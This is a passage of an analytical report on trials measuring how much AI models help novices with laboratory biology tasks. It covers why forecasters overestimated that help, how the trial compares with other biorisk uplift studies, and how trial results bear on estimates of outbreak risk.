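| Cell culture | 1.2 | 1.8 (0.9–3.5) |
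| Molecular cloning | 4.2 | 0.8 (0.4–1.9) |
| Virus production | 2.4 | 1.7 (0.7–4.1) |

The results for cell culture and virus production are compatible with what the team expected, and AI may have helped more than expected in cell culture. Only the cloning result clearly rules out the expected effect, so a good explanation of why AI fell short has to account for cloning in particular.

### The case for tacit knowledge

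The most popular explanation is that novices lacked tacit knowledge. An AI model can describe a technique, but it can't stand beside someone to guide their hands and point out what looks wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that sterile technique and judging cell health by eye may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

A big advantage of tacit knowledge as an explanation is that it applies to both arms. Participants with only the internet also lacked hands-on training, so it could account for the part of the error that has nothing to do with AI. It also fits the virologists' forecasts, if the virologists had forgotten how long it took them to learn things they now do without thinking.

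The cell culture results count against the idea that a lack of hands-on training was the main barrier. Cell culture requires careful handling over several weeks, and Hong and colleagues describe it as a task that people traditionally learn from a mentor. If a lack of training were the main barrier, the results for this task should have been among the worst. Yet 55% of the internet-only arm succeeded with no mentor and no AI, by far the best result of the three core tasks.

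Hong and colleagues also looked at which participants succeeded at cell culture. Prior biology experience made no visible difference (odds ratio 1.02 per standard deviation of experience), while higher scores on a test of reasoning with shapes and patterns were associated with success (odds ratio 1.91, interval 1.24 to 2.94). This suggests that working out what to do mattered more than having done a little of it before. But nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of relevant experience, so the comparison is between complete beginners and near-beginners. Participants also took the reasoning test at the end of the study, so most of those who dropped out never took it.

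### SecureBio's case against relying on it

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more broadly that “tacit knowledge” covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Following a procedure in the right order and recognising common failures take weeks to months, adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that treating all of these as one barrier makes it look much higher than it is, because the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

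Their evidence is that many people have learned to do laboratory work. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, some 7,500 students enter an annual competition to engineer biological systems, and amateurs work in community laboratories or at home. This shows that the skills are common, but not that people can acquire them quickly on their own, since most of those students had teachers and many studied for years.

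Active Site's trial is a better test of the estimates, and it partly supports them. Half of the internet-only arm passed the warm-up task in liquid measuring within about three days, and half succeeded at cell culture within about 45 days. Those times are roughly what Jia and colleagues would predict for people learning without supervision. The results for cloning and virus production fit less well, since more than four-fifths of the arm failed at each.

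Participants also had to plan the work themselves in limited time, so their failures may not have come from a lack of manual skill. Cell culture was open for about 53 days, and after 45 days half of the internet-only arm still hadn't qualified to start virus production. A forecaster who assumed everyone would have eight weeks for each task would have expected more successes. Active Site attributes the low success rates to a mix of difficult tasks, a short trial and inexperienced participants, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

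Jia and colleagues are mainly arguing about security policy, so they and the supporters of the tacit-knowledge explanation could both be right. Needing a skill that takes four months to learn could make most participants likely to fail in an eight-week trial but still do little to stop a patient attacker.

### Did participants use the models badly?

The models might also have helped more if the novices had known how to use them. Luca Righetti, writing for METR, says many participants may be slow to learn how to get the most out of AI. If so, the trial could underestimate how much the models would help someone with more practice.

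The usual evidence for this is that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. That figure is probably a little too high, because the Claude data didn't include files. Hong and colleagues could count uploads only to the OpenAI and Google models, so anyone who sent images only to Claude was counted as never having uploaded one. Righetti also says that more data is needed to know whether uploading images helps.

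Some people generated almost no text with the models over the eight weeks, while the heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens (word fragments). Heavier users didn't clearly do better, though they should have if the problem was that people used AI too little. The odds ratio for succeeding at cell culture was 1.39 for each standard deviation of extra use (interval 0.71 to 2.73). For image uploads it was 0.95 (interval 0.59 to 1.52).

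This evidence is weaker than it seems. The interval for overall use is wide enough to include a large benefit. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide any benefit. And Hong and colleagues ran these tests only on cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the other tasks. AI seems to have helped most with cell culture, so the tests can't show whether better use would have improved results on the cloning task.

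The amount of use is also a poor measure of skill, because a novice can send hundreds of vague questions. Prior experience with AI is a slightly better measure, but within the AI arm it wasn't associated with success at cell culture either (odds ratio 0.78, interval 0.46 to 1.31). Everyone had taken the same four-hour class, which may have narrowed the differences in skill.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants in the AI arm came to think that AI was helping them less, while those in the internet-only arm became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both arms named YouTube most often as a helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching, which would support the tacit-knowledge explanation. The result supports it a little, but participants divided their AI use among the models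 of three companies, so answers favoring AI may have been split while answers favoring video mostly went to one website. YouTube could rank above every model even if more people found AI helpful than found YouTube helpful.

Scale Labs reports that in a study done entirely on screens, non-experts with AI outscored trained experts on several tests. But test questions are already well formed and include the relevant facts, while participants in the laboratory first had to notice that something was wrong.

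### What the notebooks showed

Many of the models' answers were bad. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often gave incorrect advice on the cloning task. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, published a closer look at what happened. They focused on a planning step at the start of that task, in which people had to work out which of the supplied materials to combine and how. This step needs no manual skill, so it is a good place to look for mistakes by the models.

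Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials, and the original paper had counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people then succeeded at the whole task. This made it look as if nearly all of those who requested materials had a good plan but most failed in the lab, which would have been strong evidence that tacit knowledge matters.

The notebooks showed that only 33 people had used the right combination in their last attempt, and 4 of those had used an unsuitable method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original count had implied a success rate of 12 out of 56, or 21%.

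Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate for the hands-on step "could be as high as 41%". They are right to treat this as an upper estimate, because the people who found a workable plan were probably more careful or more able than the rest, and might have been better at lab work too. However, the figure could be too low, because someone who found the right plan only in the last week had little time to carry it out. Even on this more favourable count, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, so practical difficulties remained important.

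Mistakes at this one step could account for about half of the 11-point error about AI's help. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people in the AI arm would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. In the trial, a third of those who succeeded at cloning finished all three core tasks. At that rate, about 8 people, or 11% of the arm, would have finished all three. That is nearly 6 points above the actual result but still far short of 27%. The real share of the error may well be smaller, because 41% is the upper estimate.

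Wrong advice from AI also can't explain why the internet-only arm did worse than people expected, because participants in that arm had no AI. Something else made the tasks hard for both arms. It could have been the manual skill required, but planning without AI and finishing everything in eight weeks are also difficult.

Nelly Mak of SecureBio is an author of both the reanalysis and the article on tacit knowledge, so the two shouldn't count as independent opinions. But the recoding is based on what participants wrote in their notebooks, which other researchers could check.

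### Better models, but not perfect ones

Models from 2026 avoid several of these mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models were much less reliable when people worded their questions poorly. Bad advice is therefore hard to separate from bad use. If an older model answers a novice's vague question incorrectly and a newer model answers the same question correctly, both the wording and the older model contributed to the error. A forecaster should therefore expect AI to help more in a repeat of the trial with newer models, even if the new participants are no better at using them.

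*BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026), which tests whether AI models can produce complete plans for cloning work, is a reason not to expect too much. The strongest system, GPT-6 Astra, passed on 27% of its planning attempts and left 14 of the 50 tasks unsolved even with ten tries at each. The failed plans typically looked complete and well reasoned, but contained mistakes that a novice would miss and only someone with experience would notice.

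The two findings are compatible. The trial gave participants a fixed set of materials to choose from, and Hong and colleagues say that their cloning task was simpler than real cloning work. A model could easily get better at choosing materials and still fail to design a whole experiment. Participants could also test their results and try again, which gave them a chance to discover that a convincing plan was wrong.

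### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The easiest next step is to count workable plans in the internet-only arm's notebooks in the same way. At least 14 of its 76 members must have had one, because 14 succeeded at cloning. If the total is close to 29, as in the AI arm, AI gave people no advantage in planning. If it is closer to 14, AI helped with planning but its users did worse in the lab, which would be surprising and would again suggest that practical skill was the obstacle.

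A small new trial could directly test how much planning matters. Researchers would give a random half of the participants a correct plan for a harmless version of the task and leave the other half to make their own with AI. The plan should help many more people succeed if bad advice is the main problem, but make little difference if the main problem is a lack of hands-on skill. With about 85 people in each group and a one-sided test, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 16% to 32%. It would need only one of the three core tasks, so it could be much shorter than the original trial.

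To test whether people use AI badly, researchers need to change the users and keep the models the same. They could give some participants several days of training with AI instead of four hours, or have an experienced user put the novices' questions to the model. Repeating the study with newer models isn't enough, because the public will also have had more practice with AI by then. Giving newer models the original participants' questions, word for word, is more informative because only the models change.

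Parry and colleagues published the respondents' numbers but not their reasons, so nobody can tell how many had considered bad advice, practical skill or the time limit. The next survey could ask for a forecast of each stage: how many people will start a task, how many will have a workable plan, and how many of those will succeed. With the current questions, researchers can't distinguish a superforecaster who expects too many good plans from a virologist who expects too many people to have the skill to carry them out.

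## How the forecasts compare with other tests of AI help in biology

Forecasters expected AI to help novices in Active Site's trial much more than it did. In an earlier survey about AI and biology, they had underestimated AI, expecting it to take years to reach a standard it reached within months.

### A virology test that AI passed early

According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 multiple-choice questions on troubleshooting, and 57 virologists contributed to it. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and test-takers must select all the true ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert virologists scored 22% on average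 when they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI and their colleagues.

From December 2024 to February 2025, TIME reported, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the resulting study published in July 2025, reports that the median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model was already matching the top virologists in April 2025, about two months after the survey ended, so the forecast was at least five years too late.

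The experts' error is unlikely to have come from a lack of biological knowledge. Most of them had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. The Forecasting Research Institute says that AI had probably also reached another of the survey's milestones, a strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, though most experts had expected the milestones to be reached between 2030 and 2040.

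The respondents may have misjudged how good AI already was rather than how fast it was improving. They didn't know that SecureBio was testing AI models on these questions while they were answering the survey. Suppose the best team scores 40% and AI gains 6 percentage points a year. A forecaster who thinks AI currently scores 10% will expect it to catch up in five years. If it actually scores 35%, it will catch up in less than one, even though the forecaster was right about the pace. A future survey could separate these two mistakes by asking for AI's current score as well as when it will match the best team.

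### The wider record on AI test scores

Forecasts of other AI tests have often been too low as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on long-term risks, people predicted AI's scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). They also predicted when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The institute reports the probability each group gave to what happened.

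| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave every outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended heavily on how fast AI models were improving, so together they probably provide little more evidence than a single outcome, which would favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

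The same tournament included questions on climate technology, and both groups were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. So people in one tournament underestimated AI's performance on tests and overestimated progress with physical equipment, which resembles the pair of errors in biology. Superforecasters expected less change than experts on both subjects, which made them less accurate about AI but more accurate about climate technology. This fits the suspicion that a habit of low forecasts helped them in Active Site's trial.

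In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. Most other members of the same forecasting panel predicted a lower score, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

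Other people forecast FrontierMath well, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a survey in which the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Todd's panel answered later but expected a lower score than this even for the end of 2026. The survey's forecasters were also about right on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Their forecast of 60% on a test of simple computer use looked close when the reported score was 66.3%, but a correction later raised that score to 72.6%.

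One possible reason for the better forecasts is that forecasters had a recent score to start from. On FrontierMath it was 2%, or 24% counting the newly announced o3, so they knew that one model had just made a large jump. The virologists' test was new and had no published AI scores, and nobody had recorded how novices did at Active Site's tasks. A starting score also makes it possible to compare forecasts with simple rules. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than two such rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Organizers of any forecast about AI tests should publish a trend extrapolation next to the human forecasts.

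### How people can be too low and too high

A forecaster can underestimate an AI model and still overestimate how much it will help. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a model gives good advice 30% of the time and that novices carry out 80% of the good advice. The forecaster should then expect 24% of novices to succeed. If the true figures are 60% and 10%, only 6% will succeed, a quarter of the forecast.

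Learning that they had underestimated AI on the virology test may have contributed to forecasters' overestimate of what novices could do with it in the laboratory. The test result had been public for months when Parry and colleagues ran their survey, and finding out that AI could match a team of virologists was a good reason to raise an estimate. AI Frontiers similarly concluded from such results that widely available AI can help anyone working with viruses get past practical problems. That could well be true of people who already do such work, but a novice first has to describe the problem well enough for the model to help.

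Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the people who knew most about AI's test scores should have made the highest forecasts for the AI arm. The organizers of the next survey could test this by asking respondents, before they forecast, how well current models do on the virology test.

### Uplift studies without forecasts

Several other studies have measured how much AI helps people with biological tasks, but no advance forecasts of their results are known. In a study by RAND (2024), teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack with limited resources. OpenAI also published a study in 2024, with biologists and students as participants. In the Los Alamos pilot, laboratory employees with no bench experience tried a basic genetic engineering exercise. Zhang and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave novices only computer-based tasks. Amazon's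 study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. Anthropic has run trials with PhD-level biologists and described them in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

| Study | Participants | Task | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people in 15 teams | Attack plan, graded by experts | No significant gain with AI | p = 0.64 |
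| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology PhDs, 50 students | Written answers, graded out of 10 | Accuracy up 0.88 points for PhDs and 0.25 for students | Not significant |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 novices | Wet-lab exercise | 3 of 5 finished with AI, 1 of 5 without (first attempt) | One-sided p = 0.26 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Eight sets of screen tasks | About 17% correct with AI, 5% without | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
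| Amazon's study, 2026 | 527 novices, about a quarter in biology | Attack plan, graded by experts | Material uplift only for radiological plans | Gains had to pass two significance tests |
| Anthropic, 2025 | PhD-level biologists | Written virology task | Score 1.97 times as high with AI | Small trial |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 PhD-level biologists | Written plans | Score of 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without | Significant |

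The p-value for Los Alamos comes from Fisher's exact test on the first-attempt counts. With so few people, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time if AI made no difference.

RAND's study was also very small. Its 45 participants worked in teams that each wrote one plan, so there were only 15 plans to compare. If about half of the teams had AI, it would have had to raise scores by about one and a half standard deviations, a very large effect, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. The participants also varied in how much they knew about biology and AI, as Peppin and colleagues note, which would have made the scores noisier. RAND's result is therefore good evidence that the models, which dated from the summer of 2023, didn't transform attack planning, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

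OpenAI's study had more participants and used a version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. Amazon's paper lists OpenAI's work among assessments without control groups, but OpenAI's study had control groups of biologists and students who used only the internet. The biologists gained more than three times as much accuracy from AI as the students did. Neither gain was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that experts benefit more.

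### What counts as no uplift

Amazon's study was much larger than RAND's, but its rule for finding uplift was strict. One group of novices wrote plans with AI from the start, while another wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second. In both comparisons, AI had to produce a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scale, after correcting for the number of outcomes measured. If a real effect had an 80% chance of passing each comparison, and the two were independent, it would pass both only 64% of the time.

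The correction also matters. In biology, 49 people had AI from the start, and 90 wrote plans without it. An ordinary two-sided test with those numbers has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation. If the researchers corrected for 20 comparisons, to take an invented number, the effect would need to be about 0.7 standard deviations. This caution protects a company from treating noise as danger, but it also means that "no material uplift" shouldn't be read as "no help". (The group sizes in the paper also add up to 531, not 527, though a difference of four people hardly matters.)

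In at least one of the four fields, AI made plans significantly better at one stage and significantly worse at the other. A forecaster asked only whether AI "improves attack plans" could have been right about one stage and wrong about the other.

Expert graders also rated the quality of the model's instructions, but such ratings can be a poor guide to uplift. The graders rated the instructions expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, yet only the radiological plans met the rule for material uplift. In biology, 19% of cases received that rating. The chemical instructions may have repeated what people could find online, or the novices may have failed to use them. Someone who had seen only the ratings would probably have predicted uplift in chemistry too.

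### The largest gain

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift than any of the other studies with novices. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17% with AI, so the risk ratio is about 3.4. They write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% with only the internet, while expert virologists scored 22%. The novices with AI scored more than five times as high as those without it, partly because the internet-only score was close to the lowest possible. Flipping coins would get up to 6% of the questions right, depending on how many statements each question had. The difference of about 23 percentage points is a safer summary, and it is still a big improvement.

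That result comes from fewer people than it appears to. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy did the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds, and each typically did a single coding task. Comparing each person's results with and without AI removes a lot of noise, but ten people are still a narrow sample of novices. Some participants also had experience testing AI models or writing prompts, so they may have used AI better than most novices would.

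Novices with AI did better than those with only the internet on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology design problem, where the AI group scored 53% and the internet-only group scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so participants had to interpret it but not search for it. If they are right, much of AI's advantage on the other tasks could come from finding information. The evidence is messy, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

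On most of the tests, AI models working alone beat the novices who were using them. This supports the idea that people often fail to get the most out of AI, but it doesn't show that this happened in Active Site's trial, where the evidence couldn't settle the question. On a computer-based test, a novice can submit the model's answer, so a novice who does worse than the model must have changed or ignored good answers, or asked the model poor questions. In a laboratory, novices also have to do the physical work, so they can fail even if they use the model well.

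Participants were also poor judges of their own answers. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. AI made them more confident overall, so their confidence would have been a poor measure of how much AI helped.

### Physical work, experience or newer models

The results seem to suggest that AI helps with tasks done on a computer but not with laboratory work. The best comparison is between Zhang and colleagues' study and Active Site's trial. Both used novices and leading models from around the middle of 2025, so newer models can't explain much of the difference between their results.

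The two headline figures are an odds ratio and a risk ratio, so one must be converted before they can be compared. At a baseline accuracy of 5%, the odds ratio of 4.16 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 3.6, with an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3. For a typical laboratory task, Hong and colleagues estimated a risk ratio of about 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The intervals overlap slightly, but the difference is probably real. If the true ratios were the same, a rough test puts the chance of a gap this large at only about 1 in 70.

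The difference in benefit between the two studies may have causes besides physical work. The screen tasks came with a well-written question, while Active Site's participants had to plan weeks of work for themselves. Some of the people in the screen study knew AI well. Participants in that study could also get partial credit across many questions, whereas Active Site's had to produce a working result. Active Site found the smaller benefit even though it turned the safety classifiers off, while Zhang and colleagues mostly used models as the companies offered them. Safeguards may not have made much difference, since nearly 90% of the AI users in the screen study gave no sign of difficulty with them.

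RAND's teams and Amazon's biology participants worked entirely on screens, yet AI made no significant or material difference to their plans. The benefit of AI might therefore depend less on whether people work on screens or in a laboratory than on whether they answer questions with a definite answer or do long pieces of work that they have to organize themselves, such as writing an attack plan or completing a laboratory task. This would explain the pattern among novices fairly well, though grading a plan is also noisier than marking a multiple-choice test, which makes any benefit harder to detect.

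Anthropic's trials are the main problem for that explanation, because they found clear gains on long written tasks. Experience could be the reason, since the participants were trained biologists, who can recognize a bad answer and ask a better question. The biologists in OpenAI's study also seemed to gain more than the students. But Anthropic's trials used much newer models than OpenAI's study, and different tasks and graders. AI companies also choose which tests to run on their own products. These results don't show how much of the gain came from the participants' experience and how much from the newer models.

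Comparing such ratios across years is a poor way to tell whether newer models help more, as Anthropic's figures show. The 2026 scores of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet only give a ratio of 1.73, down from 1.97 the previous year. A stronger group of biologists in the internet-only arm would lower the ratio by itself, so the drop doesn't show that the newer AI helped less. With an internet-only score of 0.37, the highest possible ratio is 2.7, which would require a perfect score in the AI arm.

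Companies have acted on much smaller trials with novices. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's results on planning how to acquire biological weapons contributed to its decision to apply stricter safety measures to Claude Opus 4. They also say that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. Caution can justify acting on weak evidence, but a trial that small can't show which kinds of people or tasks benefit most.

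None of the studies in the table tested experts in a wet lab, and the Los Alamos pilot is too small to substitute for a second large trial of novices. To find out whether physical work is the obstacle, researchers should give the same people both written and physical tasks. A repeat of Active Site's trial could do this, at very little cost compared with the trial itself, by asking participants a few written questions about each task shortly before they start it. If the AI arm did much better on the questions but no better at the lab work, the models' knowledge would not be the problem.

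To separate the effect of experience from that of model quality, a study would need a second group, made up of trained biologists, using the same models on the same tasks. Those tasks would have to be harder than a study of novices alone would require, so that the biologists had room to improve. Giving some participants the previous year's models would show what newer models add, if the older ones were still available.

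### What recorded forecasts would have added

RAND's null result would have been more useful if people had forecast beforehand how much AI would improve the scores. In 2023 many people worried that chatbots would help terrorists, but that worry could have meant expecting a gain of 5% or expecting plans to become twice as good, and the result counts against only the second. For OpenAI's study, separate forecasts for biologists and students would have shown whether anyone expected the experts to gain more. A forecast of the Los Alamos result would have added little, because with only ten participants, almost any result would have been consistent with almost any belief about how much AI helps.

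Amazon's researchers set their thresholds in advance, which prevented them from changing the definition of uplift to suit the result. But setting a threshold doesn't require predicting whether the result will meet it. With a yes or no for each of the four fields, there were 16 possible patterns, so someone flipping coins would have had a 1 in 16 chance of predicting the actual one, uplift for radiological plans alone. It is easy to explain afterward why radiological plans improved the most, but people could have explained a gain in chemical plans just as easily.

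Zhang and colleagues write that, "perhaps surprisingly", AI alone often beat novices using AI. But a reader who already knew that AI beat most virologists on the same test might have expected novices to make its answers worse. Asking forecasters to predict three scores on each test (novices with the internet, novices with AI, and AI alone) would have shown how many people were surprised, and by how much.

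Studies with many results also produce surprises by chance. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 90% range for each of eight independent test scores, there is a 57% chance that at least one score falls outside its range. An author who writes only about that score will make the study seem more surprising than it was, whereas a full set of forecasts also shows which scores fell within their ranges.

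The forecasts that people talk about go through a similar selection. People pay attention when an AI model passes a virology test five years earlier than forecast, or when AI fails to help in a laboratory trial. Few people write about accurate forecasts, such as a median of 40% when the result was 40.7%. Two well-known misses are therefore poor evidence of how often forecasts about AI and biology are wrong. They are more useful for studying the kinds of mistake forecasters make, because both came from surveys that recorded every answer before the result was known.

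After learning the results of Active Site's trial, Parry and colleagues' respondents forecast the results of a repeat. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI arm would finish the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in a repeat in 2030. For 2026, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. With 77 people in the AI arm, the result would fall in that narrow range only if exactly five people finished, which would happen only about 18% of the time if the true rate were 7%. The range shows how closely the respondents agreed, not how sure each of them was, but they seem to have moved their forecasts almost all the way to the result they had just seen.

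The forecast for 2030 is harder to defend. Before the result, the median respondent expected 27% of people to finish with mid-2025 models. The median forecast for 2030 models is now 11%. The trial gave good reason to think that the tasks were harder than expected, but very little evidence about how fast AI would improve. The 2026 models already avoid several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and forecasters have underestimated this kind of improvement before. If the true rate in a 2026 repeat is 7%, there is about a 4% chance that ten or more of the 77 people in the AI arm will finish. A result that high would suggest that forecasters lowered their estimates too much after the first trial.

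## How a trial result changes estimates of outbreak risk

A repeat of Active Site's trial could produce a result within months, but we would learn little about the risk of an outbreak from even a full year without one. Parry and colleagues used conditional forecasts to link trial results to outbreak risk. They asked respondents to imagine a 2026 repeat with newer models, assume a particular result, and then estimate the risk of an outbreak.

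An outbreak counted if it was human-caused and either killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage in 2028. This included accidents, such as a laboratory leak, as well as deliberate attacks. A trial of novices has little bearing on accidents among professionals, so even a startling result should change only part of the estimate.

| Assumed completion rate in the AI arm | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
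|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

In the 25% case, respondents assumed that only 5% of the internet-only arm finished, so AI would have multiplied the completion rate by five. Their median risk estimate rose by a factor of only 2.3. That increase would result if a third of the risk came from people like the trial's participants and only that third grew in proportion to their completion rate. The new risk would then be 2/3 + 5 × 1/3, or 2.3 times the old one. For the 50% case, the same assumption gives 4 times the old risk, close to the respondents' 4.3. Respondents may have reasoned differently, but their answers are consistent with a belief that novices account for a substantial part of the risk, but not most of it.

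Respondents saw a closer link between the trial and the ability to make a whole virus. Most thought that success at the trial's separate tasks would correlate strongly with success at the full process over several months.

### What a rise from 0.3% to 0.7% implies

Bayes' rule connects the rise in risk to a belief about the trial:

P(outbreak, given the result) / P(outbreak) = P(result, given an outbreak) / P(result)

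The left side is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Someone who gives these two figures must therefore think the 25% result is 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for an outbreak as it is overall.

A forecaster might expect, out of 100,000 possible futures, an outbreak in 300 and the 25% result in 10,000. If the risk after that result is 0.7%, 70 of those 10,000 futures contain an outbreak. The other 230 outbreaks are among the remaining 90,000 futures, a risk of about 0.26%, compared with 0.3% overall. So a forecaster who would raise their estimate after a high result must lower it slightly if that result does not occur, rather than leave it unchanged.

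A conditional forecast of outbreak risk treats the trial result as evidence about the risk, not as a cause of it. If someone tampered with the trial so that it reported 25%, nobody would be in more danger. A genuine 25% would be worrying partly because of what else it implied, for example that AI was probably also helping trained biologists, or that it was improving faster than expected.

The forecast can also understate the danger. METR urges AI companies to decide in advance which trial results would trigger stronger safeguards. A respondent who expects companies to follow this advice might give nearly the same outbreak risk for every result, even if they believe that novices with AI would be very dangerous if nobody reacted. To separate these beliefs, the survey could include two questions about the risk, one assuming that safeguards stay as they are and one without that assumption.

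### How respondents reacted to the real result

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning that AI had made no significant difference. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

If the 35 people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, the chance of at least 26 lowering them would have been about 0.3%, so the downward shift was probably real. The size of the change in the median is much less certain. The main text gives the original median for all 77 respondents as 0.3%, but a footnote implies that it was 0.2% for all 77 and 0.3% for the 65 who answered twice. If the footnote is right, leaving out the other 12 changed the median as much as the trial did.

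The estimates also came much closer together. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues suggest that seeing the trial's result and each other's forecasts produced greater consensus. Respondents saw both, and people often move towards a group's view without learning anything new about the subject, so nobody can tell how much of the narrowing came from the trial.

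Copying explains the downward shift less well. Half of the respondents started at or below the median, so if people had only moved towards the middle, about as many should have gone up as down. The trial is the obvious reason more went down, although respondents could also have read other news about AI and biology during those three months. To separate the two effects, the next survey could show a random half of the respondents only the result and the other half only the group's forecasts, before showing everyone both.

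The 15 people who had forecast the trial best differed little from the rest on outbreak risk. Their median was 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after it. The gap between 0.18% and 0.3% is tiny beside a 200-fold disagreement, and it may have nothing to do with accuracy, because ten of the 15 were superforecasters, who had also tended to give lower biological risks than experts in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

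Six of the 15 (40%) lowered their estimates, the same share as in the whole group. This is a little surprising, since they had predicted the trial best and so had the least to learn from it. But most of them had probably still overestimated how much AI would help, as superforecasters generally did.

### Whether people update as they say they will

The respondents' conditional forecasts roughly show how much the result should have lowered their risk estimates. Before the result, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI arm to finish with 2025 models, and presumably at least as many with 2026 models, which corresponds to a risk of at least 0.7% in the table. After the result, the median forecast for a 2026 repeat was 7%, which corresponds to about 0.34% by linear interpolation between the table's first two rows. The risk estimate should therefore have roughly halved, but it fell by about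 a third.

The change implied by the table agrees fairly well with the actual change, but both implied levels are too high. The table implies 0.7% and then 0.34%, while the respondents' actual medians were 0.3% and then 0.2%. Medians can mislead here, because the person in the middle on one question may be near the top on another. The comparison also depends on whether respondents made the table's conditional forecasts before or after the result. Parry and colleagues have each person's answers and could check how many people changed their estimates as much as their own first-survey forecasts implied.

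In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, published in July 2025, the median expert gave a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. AI had already done so by the time the survey came out. The first survey about Active Site's trial began later, before respondents knew the trial's result, yet the median risk was still 0.3%. At least three-quarters of respondents gave 1% or less.

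The difference between the two questions makes the estimates harder to explain. The later question also included outbreaks that do $1 trillion in damage, which can only make the event more likely, so the later estimate should have been a little higher.

The samples differed too. The 1.5% came from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, while superforecasters made up 30 of the 77 people in the later survey. The institute reports that the 22 generalist forecasters in the earlier survey gave results similar to the experts', which is some evidence that including superforecasters did not pull the later median down. The individuals in the two surveys may still have held different views, which is hard to rule out with groups this small.

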